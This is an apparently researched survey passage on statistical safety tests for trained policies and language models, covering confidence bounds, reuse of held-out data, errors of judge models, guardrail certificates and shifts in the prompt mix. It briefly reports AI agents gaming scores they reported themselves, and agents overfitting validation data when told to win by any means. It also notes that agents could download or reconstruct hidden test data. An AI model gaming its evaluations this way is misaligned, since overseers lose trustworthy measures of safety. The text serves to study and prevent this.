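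A developer can instead compute simultaneous bounds on both safety and usefulness. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Audit-First VAPO*, do this for filters on a language model's training updates. During training, an automatic checker grades the model's answers, and a wrong grade can push the model in the wrong direction. A filter accepts an update, skips it, or asks a second checker. For every filter on a list fixed in advance, Hu and colleagues compute Hoeffding bounds on the share of accepted updates that are harmful, the share of all updates accepted, and the use of the second checker. Among the filters that meet the limits on all three, they choose the one with the highest lower bound on the share accepted. That bound remains valid after the choice. If no filter passes, they skip every update.

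The harmful share of accepted updates is hard to bound directly because it is a ratio. With a limit of 8%, Hu and colleagues give a harmful accepted update a score of 0.92, a harmless accepted one −0.08, and a skipped one zero. As long as the filter accepts something, the average score is zero or less exactly when the harmful share is within the limit. Hoeffding's inequality can then bound this average of single-case scores in place of the ratio. With twenty filters, the extra bounds bring the total to 60, which raises the margin from 5.5 to 6.0 points for 1,000 updates and δ = 0.05.

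### Bounds without held-out data

The developer would not need held-out data if simultaneous bounds could cover every policy that the search might return, but the list of policies would be enormous. For the rule with 1,000 yes-or-no settings, dividing δ equally among the policies would give a Hoeffding margin of 59 percentage points on 1,000 cases.

PAC-Bayes bounds make this approach practical for some large classes by dividing δ unequally. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct".) In a simple version, the developer fixes a code that describes every possible policy in bits, with no description forming the start of another. A policy with a description of L bits gets a share δ · 2^(−L). These shares add up to at most δ, so the bounds hold for all policies at once, with a margin of

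√((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

If there are K policies with equally long descriptions, L is log₂ K and the margin is the same as the Bonferroni margin. Otherwise, the simpler the policy, the narrower its margin. The developer can use all the data for both training and the bound, provided that the code used to describe the policies was fixed beforehand.

In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) apply a tighter bound of this kind to language models that judge whether a response is safe. They start from a trained judge with up to 8 billion parameters and adapt it to a new set of safety rules. Only the adaptation counts towards L, because the original model was fixed in advance. This holds only if the original model did not learn from the data used for the bound.

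LoRA, the usual way to adapt such a model, adds a small set of trainable weights. On the largest data set, with 300,567 examples, these weights took between 0.8 million and 28 million bits to describe. Even at 0.8 million bits, the simple formula gives a margin of 96 percentage points, and the bounds for LoRA were useless on all four data sets. Lamb and colleagues' method, LoRA-GT, can learn as little as one number for each of the model's 32 layers. It rounds each number to two bits and stores one 16-bit scale for all of them, for a total of 80 bits. On the largest data set, its upper bounds on the judges' error rates were between 16.9% and 22.6%.

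The low complexity comes with lower accuracy. The LoRA-GT judges' error rates on the test cases were 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher than the LoRA judges'. With that much data, a held-out test seems the better choice. Setting aside 10,000 examples would give a Hoeffding margin of 1.2 percentage points for any judge, including the more accurate LoRA judges.

Lamb and colleagues recommend their method mainly for when labelled data are scarce, and their smallest data set had 792 examples. On that set, the simple formula gives a margin of 19 points for an 80-bit adaptation and 6 points for a test on a held-out half of the examples. Their bound is tighter than the simple formula, but so is the exact binomial bound for a held-out test. The advantage of the PAC-Bayes approach is that the judge can learn from all 792 examples instead of 396. Lamb and colleagues also use their bound to study what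 makes a judge reliable on new cases. In their experiments, it depended more on the complexity of the adaptation than on the size of the original model, which a held-out error rate alone would not have shown.

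## Using the held-out data again after seeing a result

A developer whose candidate fails the safety test will usually change the policy and want to test it again. New held-out data can take months to collect, so the developer may be tempted to run the second test on the same D2. This is adaptive reuse, which means testing a new policy on held-out data whose earlier results influenced how the developer made that policy. The corrections for testing several policies do not cover adaptive reuse without changes, because they require the developer to fix the list of policies before seeing any result.

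### How a result gets into the next policy

The held-out estimate is unbiased only if the developer fixes the policy before consulting D2. The first candidate meets this condition, but the second fails it if the developer would have made a different policy after seeing a different result. The second candidate then depends on D2 as well as D1, so chance patterns in D2 can influence the policy that D2 is supposed to test.

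Even if each result reveals very little, choosing a policy based on many results can make it look much safer than it is. Suppose a chatbot's policy has 100 switches, and each switch chooses between two responses to a different 1% of prompts. Each response is harmful for 10% of those prompts, independently of the other, so the true harm rate is 10% at every setting. The developer has 1,000 held-out prompts, about ten for each switch, and learns only whether flipping each switch lowers the measured harm rate. Keeping the setting with the lower measured rate each time brings the policy's measured harm rate down to about 5%, while the true rate stays at 10%. If the developer had instead picked the best of 100 unrelated policies from a fixed list, the winner's measured harm rate would have been only about 2.4 percentage points too low.

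### Two algorithms that keep learning

Thomas and colleagues met this problem in 2015, when they extended their procedure to data that arrive over time. They described two versions, Daedalus and Daedalus2, which repeat the same round:

1. Run the best policy accepted so far and record a new batch of results.
2. Add a fifth of the batch to the selection data and the rest to the held-out data.
3. Search for a candidate on the selection data and test it on the held-out data.
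4. Accept the candidate if it passes and is also predicted to do better than every policy accepted before.

After accepting a policy, Daedalus discards its held-out data and starts collecting again. After a refusal it keeps them. Daedalus2 never discards any.

In Daedalus, each round has a chance of at most δ of accepting an unsafe policy, so the total over k rounds can reach kδ. The paper prints 2δ for k rounds, which must be a slip. Daedalus2 has the same guarantee until it first changes the policy. After that, its safety test is no longer exactly unbiased, because it tests the next candidate partly on old held-out data that influenced that candidate. The held-out data helped decide which policy Daedalus2 accepted, that policy produced the next batch, and part of that batch went into the search for the next candidate.

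Thomas and colleagues nevertheless recommend Daedalus2. They argue that old test data do little to bias later searches towards policies that would pass on those data, while a held-out set that grows every round is a large advantage. They also expected their concentration inequality to be conservative enough to far outweigh the error from reuse.

The low error rates described earlier, on Mountain Car and the other test problems, were for Daedalus2, and there is no figure for Daedalus to compare them with. In addition, an error could occur only when the search proposed a policy worse than the initial one, and such proposals may have been rare in these problems regardless of how the test data were used.

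### Counting the policies that the feedback could have led to

The possible damage depends on how much the developer learns from D2, which can be measured in bits. A pass-or-fail answer has two possible values and carries at most one bit. An answer with A possible values carries at most log₂ A bits. If the answers so far add up to k bits, Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, gives a margin that remains valid however the developer uses them. For n held-out cases with scores in a range of width b, it is

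b √( ((k + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ).

The proof turns adaptive reuse back into a list of policies fixed in advance:

1. Fix D1 and any random numbers that the search uses. The first policy is then fixed too. The second can depend on D2 only through the first answer, so with pass-or-fail answers there are two possible second policies, four possible third policies, and so on.
2. In principle, the developer could write down this whole tree of policies before looking at D2. For each policy in it, the held-out cases are an ordinary independent sample.
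3. With k bits of feedback, there are at most 2ᵏ points in the tree at which a test can take place. Adding the policy that the developer started from leaves the total at no more than 2ᵏ⁺¹.
4. Apply Hoeffding's inequality to each policy in the tree at level δ/2ᵏ⁺¹. All the bounds hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ, and the margin is b √(ln(2ᵏ⁺¹/δ) / 2n), which is the formula above.

The developer follows only one path through the tree, but the bounds cover every path. The table gives the margin for a harm rate measured on 1,000 cases with δ = 0.05.

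| Feedback already received from D2 | Margin (points) |
|---|---|
| None, and only one test | 3.9 |
| 10 bits: ten pass-or-fail answers, or one exact count of harms | 7.3 |
| 100 bits: a hundred pass-or-fail answers, or ten exact counts | 19 |

The first row uses Hoeffding's inequality for a single policy. Setting k = 0 in the formula would give 4.3 points, because the formula also counts the starting policy. An exact count of harms in 1,000 cases reveals a lot, about 10 bits, because it has 1,001 possible values.

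The developer with the 100 switches received 100 bits, and the final policy looked 5 points safer than it was, well within the 19-point margin. The margin has to cover the worst case, and real searches will usually inflate the score less. But the margin could not be much smaller in general, because Gallego also proves that yes-or-no comparisons alone can inflate a measured score by an amount proportional to √(k/n) if the policies are flexible enough.

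The count covers only what the developer learns about D2 from the answers, not what they learn in other ways, such as by reading the records or having near-copies of them in D1.

The formula also gives a rough check on the argument for Daedalus2. On Mountain Car, each batch of data had 50 attempts, and 40 of them went to the test set, so Daedalus2 has 720 held-out attempts after 18 batches. If only the 17 earlier pass-or-fail answers had leaked, the margin would be about 10% of the score range. A test on the newest 40 attempts alone would have a margin of 19%, so keeping the older data is better even with the wider margin that reuse requires. The comparison somewhat favors Daedalus2, because Daedalus2 also uses the held-out data to estimate which accepted policy to run next, which leaks more than a pass or a fail, and because its later data come from policies that earlier results helped to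 choose.

### Retrying until a policy passes

The cost is much lower for a developer who stops at the first pass. The second policy then exists only if the first failed, the third only if the first two failed, and so on. Instead of a tree with 1,023 policies after ten tests, there is a single path of failures with ten. All ten are fixed once D1 is, so the developer can divide δ by ten, as for a list. With 1,000 cases the margin is

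√(ln(10/0.05) / 2,000) = 5.1 points.

With the exact binomial test and a limit of 7%, a policy can then pass with up to 49 harms, compared with 56 for a single test. A policy with a true harm rate of 5% passes about 48% of the time, down from 83%. If the developer instead ran every test at the full 5% significance level, the chance of releasing an unsafe policy could be as high as 50%.

A margin of 5.1 points is enough for ten tries only if the developer learns nothing from each test except that the policy failed. If the developer also learns the number of harms, which for a failing policy can be anything from 50 to 1,000, there are 951 possible second policies and 951⁹ possible tenth ones. The margin then rises to about 18 points. An engineer who hears that the last version "only just missed" learns less than the exact count, but the hint still increases the number of possible next policies.

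The developer also has to either choose the maximum number of tries beforehand or use shares of δ that shrink fast enough to allow any number. One such rule gives the t-th test a share of δ/(t(t + 1)), and these shares never add up to more than δ. With this rule, the margin is 4.3 points for the first test and 6.2 for the tenth.

In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) use this rule in a method for systems that continue after a pass. They study programs that repeatedly modify themselves and keep a modification if it beats the current version on a fixed evaluation set. The only feedback the search receives is which modification, if any, the test accepted. With one proposal per round, the number of possible histories depends on how many proposals have passed. Before the tenth test, there is one history with no passes, nine with one pass and 36 with two.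 Each test's share of δ depends on how many possible histories have the same number of passes as the actual one. Every acceptance therefore makes later tests stricter, while a long run of refusals has little effect on them.

### The reusable holdout

Sometimes a developer needs more than a pass or a fail. Dwork and colleagues designed a program called Thresholdout that gives numerical answers and still protects the held-out data. The developer can do anything with D1 but can reach D2 only through the program, which works as follows:

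1. Before the first question, set a threshold, such as 4 percentage points, and a budget for the number of times the program may correct the developer.
2. For each policy that the developer submits, compute the average score on D1 and on D2.
3. If the two averages differ by less than the threshold plus some random noise, return the average from D1. The developer learns only that this figure is roughly right.
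4. If they differ by more, return the average from D2 with random noise added, draw new noise for the threshold, and deduct one from the budget.
5. When the budget reaches zero, stop answering.

As in *SNPL*, the noise makes the results insensitive to any one record, a property called differential privacy. A developer who can hardly tell whether a given record is in D2 can't tailor a policy to chance features of D2. Dwork and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every answer is within a chosen tolerance of the true value until the budget runs out. The number of held-out cases needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions, and roughly with the square root of the budget. A developer can therefore ask many questions as long as the figures from D1 are usually right, but a search that repeatedly overfits D1 will soon use up the budget.

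The program was tested on data with no signal. The training and held-out sets each had 10,000 records, and each record had 10,000 random attributes and a label decided by a coin toss, so no rule could predict the labels of new records better than chance. The simulated analyst picked the attributes that correlated most strongly with the label in the training data, kept those whose correlation had the same sign in the held-out data, and combined them by vote to predict the label. With 500 attributes, this rule was right more than 63% of the time on both sets, but only half the time on fresh data.

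Ordinary multiple testing is unlikely to produce so large an error. If the analyst had tested 10,000 rules from a fixed list on these held-out data, then by Hoeffding's inequality, with at least 95% probability, none would have looked more than 2.5 points better than it was. The error was 13 points because the analyst used the held-out data to check each attribute and then combined hundreds that looked slightly better than they were by chance, much as the developer did with the 100 switches.

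With Thresholdout, the same analyst no longer overfitted the held-out data, and the reported accuracy was close to the true 50%. It could still be off by up to 4 points, because the program returns the training figure whenever the gap between the training and held-out figures is below the threshold. In a second experiment, 20 of the attributes had a weak real connection with the label, and the analyst still found a good rule. In both experiments, Dwork and colleagues used lower parameter values than their proof requires and a different kind of noise from the one it assumes, so the formal guarantee does not cover the results. The results do show that the idea can work with 10,000 cases.

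### How much harm does reuse do in practice?

Machine-learning researchers have reused public test sets for years, with less damage than the theory allows. In 2018 and 2019, Recht and colleagues built new test sets for two image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using the original collection methods. Accuracy was 3–15% lower on the new CIFAR-10 set and 11–14% lower on the new ImageNet set. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) attribute most of this drop to differences between the old and new images rather than to reuse, and report that the ranking of the models hardly changed. Roelofs and colleagues (2019) examined more than 100 competitions on the website Kaggle, where entrants see scores from one test set while they work and a second set decides the result. They found little sign of substantial overfitting.

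One explanation is that competing models make similar predictions, so the best score owes less to luck. Another comes from Blum and Hardt (2015), who designed a leaderboard that changes only when an entry clearly beats the best so far. Researchers who ignore small differences treat an ordinary leaderboard in much the same way, so they get little information from it.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested this second idea with AI agents that develop machine-learning models. On eight data sets, agents that saw exact scores for up to several hundred attempts showed no overfitting. Agents that learned only whether each attempt had beaten the best so far did as well or slightly better on fresh data. These yes-or-no answers also allow a formal bound, because they limit the number of possible histories. With 50 attempts and seven improvements, there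 are about 14 million possible sequences of answers, far fewer than the 2⁴⁹ possible without a limit on improvements. For 5,000 cases, the simple version of the bound gives a margin of at most 4.7 points. The actual gaps between the reused and fresh data were 0 to 1.9 points.

The same agents overfitted badly under other conditions. Bertran and colleagues gave them direct access to the validation records, told them to maximise the validation score by any means, and in several tasks made memorising more rewarding. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on fresh data. So the earlier success depended on what the agents could see and what they were asked to do.

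Fregonara and colleagues are less concerned about reuse. They trained 36,000 models and compared choosing the settings on the test set with choosing them on separate validation data. Choosing on the test set inflated the scores, but in 20 of 24 combinations of benchmark and model type, the average inflation was smaller than the normal variation between runs. On the two image-type benchmarks, both methods chose the same settings in over 40% of runs. The rankings of models barely changed. Fregonara and colleagues argue that authors should feel free to tune on test data if they disclose it.

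That conclusion does not carry over to safety tests. Each run chose among 30 settings drawn at random, without regard to earlier results, so the experiment measured the ordinary winner's curse and not the effect of repeated feedback. Also, inflating every model's score by the same amount leaves the ranking unchanged but can change which models fall within a fixed limit. If reusing the data made a policy just over the limit look safer by half a standard error, a test with a nominal error rate of 5% would pass it about 13% of the time.

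Sun and colleagues show that reusing held-out data can lead to many wrong decisions even when it inflates the measured gains only slightly. A language model proposed up to eight changes to a classification program in each of 200 rounds, and various rules for deciding which changes to keep were applied to the same 2,000 or 10,000 cases each time. Another 50,000 cases, which none of the rules used, showed whether each accepted change was a real improvement. The final programs' gains were overstated by less than half a percentage point on average, but under the worst rule 20.7% of the accepted changes were not improvements. Requiring each change to pass an ordinary 5% test removed most of these errors. With 2,000 cases, four remained among roughly 190 accepted changes. The method that counts histories made no such errors, and its final programs were about as good as the best of the others.

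Other recent results from automated search are less reassuring. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites experiments from 2025 on MLE-bench, which tests AI agents on machine-learning competitions. Choosing each agent's final entry by its test score instead of its validation score raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points. *AIRA_2* attributes the gap partly to reuse of the validation data and partly to agents that gamed scores they reported themselves. Some of the gap must also be luck, because the same test score was used to choose the entry and to judge it. Gallego found that 16 of 53 gains from a model-driven search failed to transfer to held-out settings. Those settings differed from the ones used in the search, so this figure also reflects more than reuse.

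The reassuring history may also be a poor guide when a benchmark reports several scores. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, point out that Blum and Hardt's explanation assumes a single notion of "best". If users can weight accuracy, cost and several kinds of harm as they like, many more entries can be best under some weighting, and each one reveals something about the test data. For a fixed number of criteria, the test set needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of entries. But once the number of criteria reaches the order of that logarithm, the test set must, in the worst case, grow with the square root of the number of entries.

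Allouah and Duchi then attacked stored results from four language-model benchmarks, using thousands of entries designed to exploit the feedback. In one version, the attacker saw an entry's average score only when it set a new record. In the other, the attacker saw the separate task scores of every entry that no earlier entry beat on every task. One attack in ten produced a gap between reused and fresh data of more than 4.1 points with the simpler feedback and more than 8.4 points with the richer feedback. The attacker finished first on the reused data but not on the fresh data in 49% of trials with the simpler feedback and 95% with the richer feedback. These were deliberate attacks, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development would run into the same problem. Still, a developer who tracks ten kinds of harm on one held-out set is closer to their setting than to a Kaggle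 competition.

### Rules for a held-out set that must last

The safest rule is to use fresh data for every test. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) requires the developer to freeze each candidate before collecting a new sample and divide the error level among the candidates and the properties tested. The developer may then study each old sample in full, because the next test won't use it.

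However, splitting an existing held-out set into fresh pieces is not always the best way to use it. The table compares the margins for ten tests with 10,000 held-out cases in total and an overall δ of 0.05.

| Use of the 10,000 cases | Margin (points) |
|---|---|
| All cases in every test, stop at the first pass, reveal only "fail" | 1.6 |
| All cases in every test, reveal pass or fail, continue after a pass | 2.2 |
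| A fresh 1,000 cases for each test, reveal anything | 5.1 |
| All cases in every test, reveal the exact number of harms | 6.6 |

For a few tests with pass-or-fail answers, reusing the whole held-out set gives a much tighter bound than dividing it into a fresh piece for each test. If the answers include exact counts, dividing the set is better.

Whichever method the developer chooses, they have to settle the number of tests and the form of the answers before seeing the first result, because the margin depends on both. The answers should be as coarse as the work allows. For example, reporting a harm rate in one of eight bands carries 3 bits instead of about 10, and reduces the margin after ten answers on 1,000 cases from 19 to 11 points. Experiments by Bertran and colleagues suggest that even coarser feedback may hinder a search only slightly.

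When an AI agent runs the search, an instruction not to look at the held-out data is weak protection. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026) gives its agent a fixed number of tries, logs each one, and keeps the final test data out of the agent's workspace. In the paper's application, the researchers assembled those data only after the search had ended. Where the data already exist, the paper suggests restricting the agent's file access and turning off its internet connection, because an agent that can run code could otherwise download or reconstruct them.

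The log should record every query to D2 and the exact answer, including tests that someone abandoned or ran only out of curiosity. An outsider can then add up the bits and check the margin. If anyone has looked at the individual records, counting the answers can't account for what that person learned, so the next policy needs a new held-out set.

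## When the held-out data or the scorer do not match deployment

A developer can freeze a policy, test it once on fresh held-out cases with a valid confidence bound, and still release a harmful policy. The bound covers only the population that the held-out cases represent, and only what the scorer counts as harm. Both limits matter for language models. Users keep finding new things to ask. There are also too many responses for people to read, so developers usually have another model score them.

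### HC-RLHF

Chittepu and colleagues built a held-out safety test into reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train language models to give responses that people prefer. They call the method HC-RLHF, for "high-confidence". It starts from pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one label for the more helpful response and another for the more harmful one. Ordinary RLHF often trains a single model on both qualities, so helpfulness can make up for harm. HC-RLHF keeps them apart:

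1. Train a reward model on the helpfulness labels and a cost model on the harmfulness labels. Each turns a prompt and a response into a number.
2. Split a set of prompts into D1 and D2.
3. On D1, train the policy to earn a high reward while keeping its average cost, plus a margin, at or below a threshold τ.
4. Let the frozen policy answer the prompts in D2, score the answers with the cost model, and apply the usual safety test with a t bound.

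The safety property is

g(θ) = E[C(x, y)] − τ,

where C(x, y) is the cost of response y to prompt x. The average is over both the prompts and the randomness in the policy's responses.

The training margin is deliberately wider than the test's, to allow for the optimism of a search that predicts its own test. In standard deviations of the cost, it is

4t/√B + 2t/√m,

where B is the number of responses in a training batch, m is the number of held-out prompts and t is the constant from the t distribution. Chittepu and colleagues chose the factors 4 and 2 by experiment. With a batch of 128 responses, 4,000 held-out prompts and δ = 0.1, the training margin would be about 0.5 standard deviations and the test's margin only 0.02. A policy that meets the training constraint should therefore pass easily.

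Chittepu and colleagues ran 30 trials with a model of 1.5 billion parameters, 1,000 resampled training prompts, τ = 0 and δ = 0.1. All 30 candidates passed the test, and all 30 were safe according to the cost model on a large separate data set. For 30 independent trials without a failure, the exact binomial bound on the error rate is 9.5%, just under the 10% that δ allows. These trials resampled the same data, so 9.5% is somewhat optimistic.

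The test never refused a candidate, so the procedure would have returned the same 30 policies without it. The trials suggest that the widened margin produces policies with a low average cost, but they do not show whether the test would stop an unsafe one. Checking that would require candidates close to or above the threshold.

A second experiment compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF, an earlier method that limits the average cost without a margin or a held-out guarantee. It used a model with 3 billion parameters, 72,000 training prompts and 4,000 test prompts, with one trial at each of five thresholds (0, −4, −7, −9 and −12). HC-RLHF produced a safe policy at all five, while Safe RLHF failed at the two strictest. One trial per threshold cannot establish an error rate, as Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge. The training margin alone may also explain the difference, since a method trained to meet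 a threshold exactly will often produce a policy whose average cost is slightly above it.

### What a low average cost means

The guarantee concerns the cost model's score, which may differ from harm as people judge it. One reason is that the scale has no natural zero. The cost model learns only from comparisons, so training determines the difference between the costs of two responses to the same prompt. Adding 5 to every cost would leave these differences unchanged, but a policy with an average cost of −3 would then fail at τ = 0 instead of passing. Safe RLHF adds training terms that push the costs of harmful responses up and those of harmless responses down. Chittepu and colleagues omit these terms, so their training does not tie a cost of zero to a response people would accept.

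A policy can also have a low average cost while producing a small number of very harmful responses. If 98% of responses have a cost of −5 and 2% have a cost of 20, the average is −4.5, and with enough test prompts the policy passes at τ = −4. A developer who wants to limit the share of harmful responses should test that share directly.

Chittepu and colleagues also had a separate language model compare the two methods' responses to 100 new prompts. It rated HC-RLHF's response less harmful in 46 cases and Safe RLHF's in 29, with 25 ties. This check is useful because the judging model was not used in training. But if the methods were equally harmless, a gap at least this large would arise about 6% of the time. The comparison also does not show that either policy keeps harm below a given limit.

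### Errors of the judge

Suppose now that a judge gives a simple verdict, harmful or harmless. If p is the true harm rate, s is the share of harmful responses that the judge flags and f is the share of harmless responses that it flags by mistake, the measured rate is

sp + f(1 − p).

A judge that misses 30% of harmful responses and raises no false alarms has s = 0.7 and f = 0. A measured rate of 1% then means a true rate of 0.01/0.7, or about 1.4%. If the limit is 1.2%, the policy is unsafe, but it passes with 100,000 test prompts because the upper bound on the measured rate is about 1.05%. Testing more prompts would make this wrong decision more certain.

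False alarms raise the measured rate of harm, and even a few matter when harm is rare. If the same judge also flagged 0.5% of harmless responses, a measured rate of 1% would mean a true rate of only 0.7%.

A judge's miss rate can also change when a developer trains a policy against it. Suppose 10% of a model's responses are harmful and the judge flags 7 of every 10 harmful responses, so it misses harm in 3% of all responses. Training against the judge removes most of the harm it flags but none of the harm it misses. If the flagged share falls to 1% and the missed share stays at 3%, the true harm rate is 4%. The judge now misses three quarters of the harm, and a correction based on its old miss rate would give a harm rate of 1.4%. New test cases do not fix this when the same scorer guided the search for the policy, and biased outcome models cause the same problem in off-policy evaluation.

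Some judge models miss far more severe cases than others. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) compared judges of different sizes in a Norwegian safety audit. The smallest, with 4 billion parameters, gave a low severity or a pass to 44% of the cases that GPT-5 rated as severe. Judges with 35 and 122 billion parameters did so about 10% of the time. GPT-5 disagreed with its own severe ratings in this way 4% of the time.

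These are disagreements with a stronger model, not with people. If GPT-5 caught only 80% of the cases people would call severe, a judge that caught 90% of GPT-5's cases might catch as few as 72% of the ones people would call severe.

### Correcting the judge with human labels

A developer can correct for these errors by having people label a small random sample of the frozen policy's responses. Suppose the judge scores 100,000 responses and people label 2,000 of them without seeing its verdicts. The corrected estimate is the harm rate according to the judge on all 100,000, plus the average of the human label minus the judge's verdict on the 2,000. If the human labels are treated as correct, this estimate is unbiased however poor the judge is, for the same reason that a doubly robust estimate corrects a poor outcome model. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference.

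A good judge reduces the number of human labels needed for a given precision. In the example with a measured rate of 1% and a true rate of 1.4%, the standard error is 0.27 percentage points with the human labels alone and 0.15 with the correction. With the correction, the 2,000 labels give about the same precision as 6,300 labels alone.

One can also estimate s and f from the labelled sample and solve the formula above for p, but this is less reliable when harm is rare, because 2,000 responses would include only about 29 harmful ones. If the judge caught 20 of those, a 95% interval for s would run from about 50% to 85%. Even with no false alarms, the true harm rate could then be between 1.2% and 2%.

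For a safety test, the developer needs an upper bound rather than an estimate. Every harmful response is either one that the judge flags or one that it misses, so

harm rate ≤ share flagged + share harmful but not flagged.

The developer can use all 100,000 responses to compute an exact binomial upper bound on the share that the judge flags, and the 2,000 labelled responses to compute another on the share that are harmful but not flagged. If each bound has an error level of δ/2, their sum is an upper bound on the harm rate at level δ. The table shows typical results for δ = 0.05 when the judge flags 1% of responses and raises no false alarms.

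| Harmful responses the judge misses | True harm rate | Upper bound from the human labels alone | Upper bound from judge and labels together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1% | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| 30% | 1.4% | 2.0% | 1.9% |
| 44% | 1.8% | 2.4% | 2.4% |

The judge helps only if its miss rate is low. With a poor judge, the developer might as well ignore its verdicts and test the policy on the human labels alone. In every row, most of the uncertainty comes from the labelled sample, so scoring another million responses with the judge would barely lower the bound.

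The labels also have to describe the current policy and the current judge. Hu and colleagues enforce this in their method for filtering training updates. They record all of a filter's decisions before adding the correct labels, and they require a new certificate from fresh data whenever the automatic checker or the model that generates the answers changes. Each new certificate uses up part of the overall error level. In 60 runs with several kinds of checker error, the certified limits failed in three, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 12%.

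### What certificates for language models assume

Several recent methods offer formal bounds on the harm a language model can do, and each depends on a scorer. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) apply the exact binomial bound to a model's repeated answers to a single fixed prompt, to bound how often its answer to that prompt will be harmful. In one example, they saw no harmful answers at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0. Temperature controls how random the answers are, and a developer who changes it after the test is releasing a different policy from the one tested.

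When harmful answers are too rare to appear in a sample, Nazeri and colleagues search for them by pushing a language model's internal activations in a harmful direction. They then calculate the probability that the original model would give each harmful answer they found. The model writes one token, or piece of a word, at a time, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, and anyone with access to those can calculate it exactly. The sum of the answers' probabilities is a lower bound on the harm rate. Given the scorer's verdicts, this bound is certain, because any harmful answers the search missed could only raise the total. It can prove that a policy exceeds a harm limit, but not that the policy is within it.

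Nazeri and colleagues assume access to a "safety oracle", which may be a list of banned words, a trained classifier or a human moderator. Their bounds are exact for the oracle's labels, so if a classifier wrongly flags harmless answers, even the "certain" lower bound can be higher than the true harm rate. They also assume that an answer with a harmful start is harmful no matter what follows. An answer that quotes a threat to condemn it could violate this assumption.

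The scorer has an even larger role in *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026). The system uses a guardrail, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, to check each claim as a language model writes it. If the guardrail flags a claim as unsafe, the system rewrites it. The certificate then bounds the risk of the final response, defined as 1 minus the probability that the same guardrail assigns to the response being safe.

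The guardrail thus removes the responses it rejects and then scores the rest. Kang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the basic version of the system gives the same result as discarding every response the guardrail rejects and drawing again. Suppose 10% of the original responses are harmful and the guardrail catches 70% of them, with no false alarms. After filtering, 3 of every 93 responses are harmful, or 3.2%. The guardrail accepts all 93, so if its verdicts are simply yes or no, the measured risk is zero. The filter has cut the share of harmful responses by about two thirds, but a different scorer is needed to measure the remaining risk.

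Gautam and colleagues state that their audit's scores hold only for a fixed set of scenarios, scoring rules, judge and auditor (the model that questions the system under test). In their main analysis, the auditor and the judge influenced the scores by similar amounts. When GPT-5 was included as both an auditor and a judge, the auditor's influence was about twice the judge's. Stronger auditors also produced lower safety scores for the same models, so a harm rate depends on the auditor as well as the judge.

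### When the mix of prompts changes

Suppose 90% of the prompts in a held-out set are routine and 10% are hostile, meaning that the user is trying to get a harmful response. The policy gives a harmful response to 1% of routine prompts and 11% of hostile ones. Its overall harm rate is

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 11% = 2%.

If word spreads that the system is easy to misuse and half the prompts become hostile, the rate is

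0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 11% = 6%.

The policy has not changed, and the held-out estimate of 2% was right for the old mix. A larger sample of the old mix would only have made that estimate more precise. Chittepu and colleagues state that their guarantee assumes the same distribution of prompts in training and deployment. They warn that harmful prompts may become more common and that users may rephrase them to avoid detection.

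**Per-group bounds.** The simplest response is to test each group separately. Suppose 9,000 routine held-out prompts produce 90 harms and 1,000 hostile ones produce 110. With an error level of 2.5% for each group, the exact upper bounds on the harm rates are 1.2% and 13.1%. The harm rate is then at most 13.1% for any mix and at most 7.2% for an even mix. The developer does not have to predict the mix, but needs enough cases in the more dangerous group.

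If the developer knows the new mix, they can reweight the old cases to estimate its harm rate. For an even mix, each hostile case gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and each routine case 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. The 110 hostile harms then count as 550 and the 90 routine harms as 50, which gives 600 in 10,000, or 6%. This is importance weighting again, applied to groups of users instead of actions, and it again makes the estimate less precise. The 10,000 old cases give about as precise an estimate as 2,100 cases from the new mix would.

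**Worst-case bounds.** A developer often knows only a range for the new mix of groups. *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* (Giguere, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) presents Shifty, an algorithm that lets the user state an interval for each group's future share. Shifty finds the highest reweighted upper bound among the mixes that fit the intervals, and returns the candidate only if that bound is zero or less. If the true mix fits the intervals, its bound is no higher than this one, so the chance of returning an unfair policy is still at most δ, apart from the approximation in the t bound. With more than two groups, Shifty uses a numerical search to find the worst mix.

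The table applies these methods to the same 10,000 cases with δ = 0.05.

| Method | What the developer assumes about the new mix | Upper bound on the harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | Still 10% hostile | 2.2% |
| Worst case over a range | Between 5% and 30% hostile | 4.5% |
| Reweighting | Exactly 50% hostile | 6.9% |
| Per-group bounds | Nothing | 13.1% |

With a limit of 5%, the policy passes for hostile shares in the developer's stated range of 5% to 30%. If the hostile share then rises to 50%, the true rate is 6%, and the guarantee does not apply because the range was wrong.

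Many fairness properties count only part of each group, which affects how the data should be weighted. Suppose a bank limits the share of applicants who would not repay whose loans it approves, and expects half its future applicants to come from each of two regions. If 10% of applicants in one region and 30% in the other would not repay, the second region supplies 75% of the non-repayers, so the weights must use 75% for that region rather than 50%. The formula that Giguere and colleagues derive makes this adjustment using rates from the old data.

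They tested Shifty on 1994 US census records of 48,842 people, and on the records of Brazilian students described earlier. In the census experiment, a classifier predicted who earned more than $50,000, the fairness requirement concerned race, and the shift changed the proportions of men and women. Earlier algorithms, including ones with a held-out test, sometimes returned classifiers that were unfair after the shift, while Shifty's remained fair. With enough training data, Shifty's classifiers were as accurate as the others, and it rarely refused to return one.

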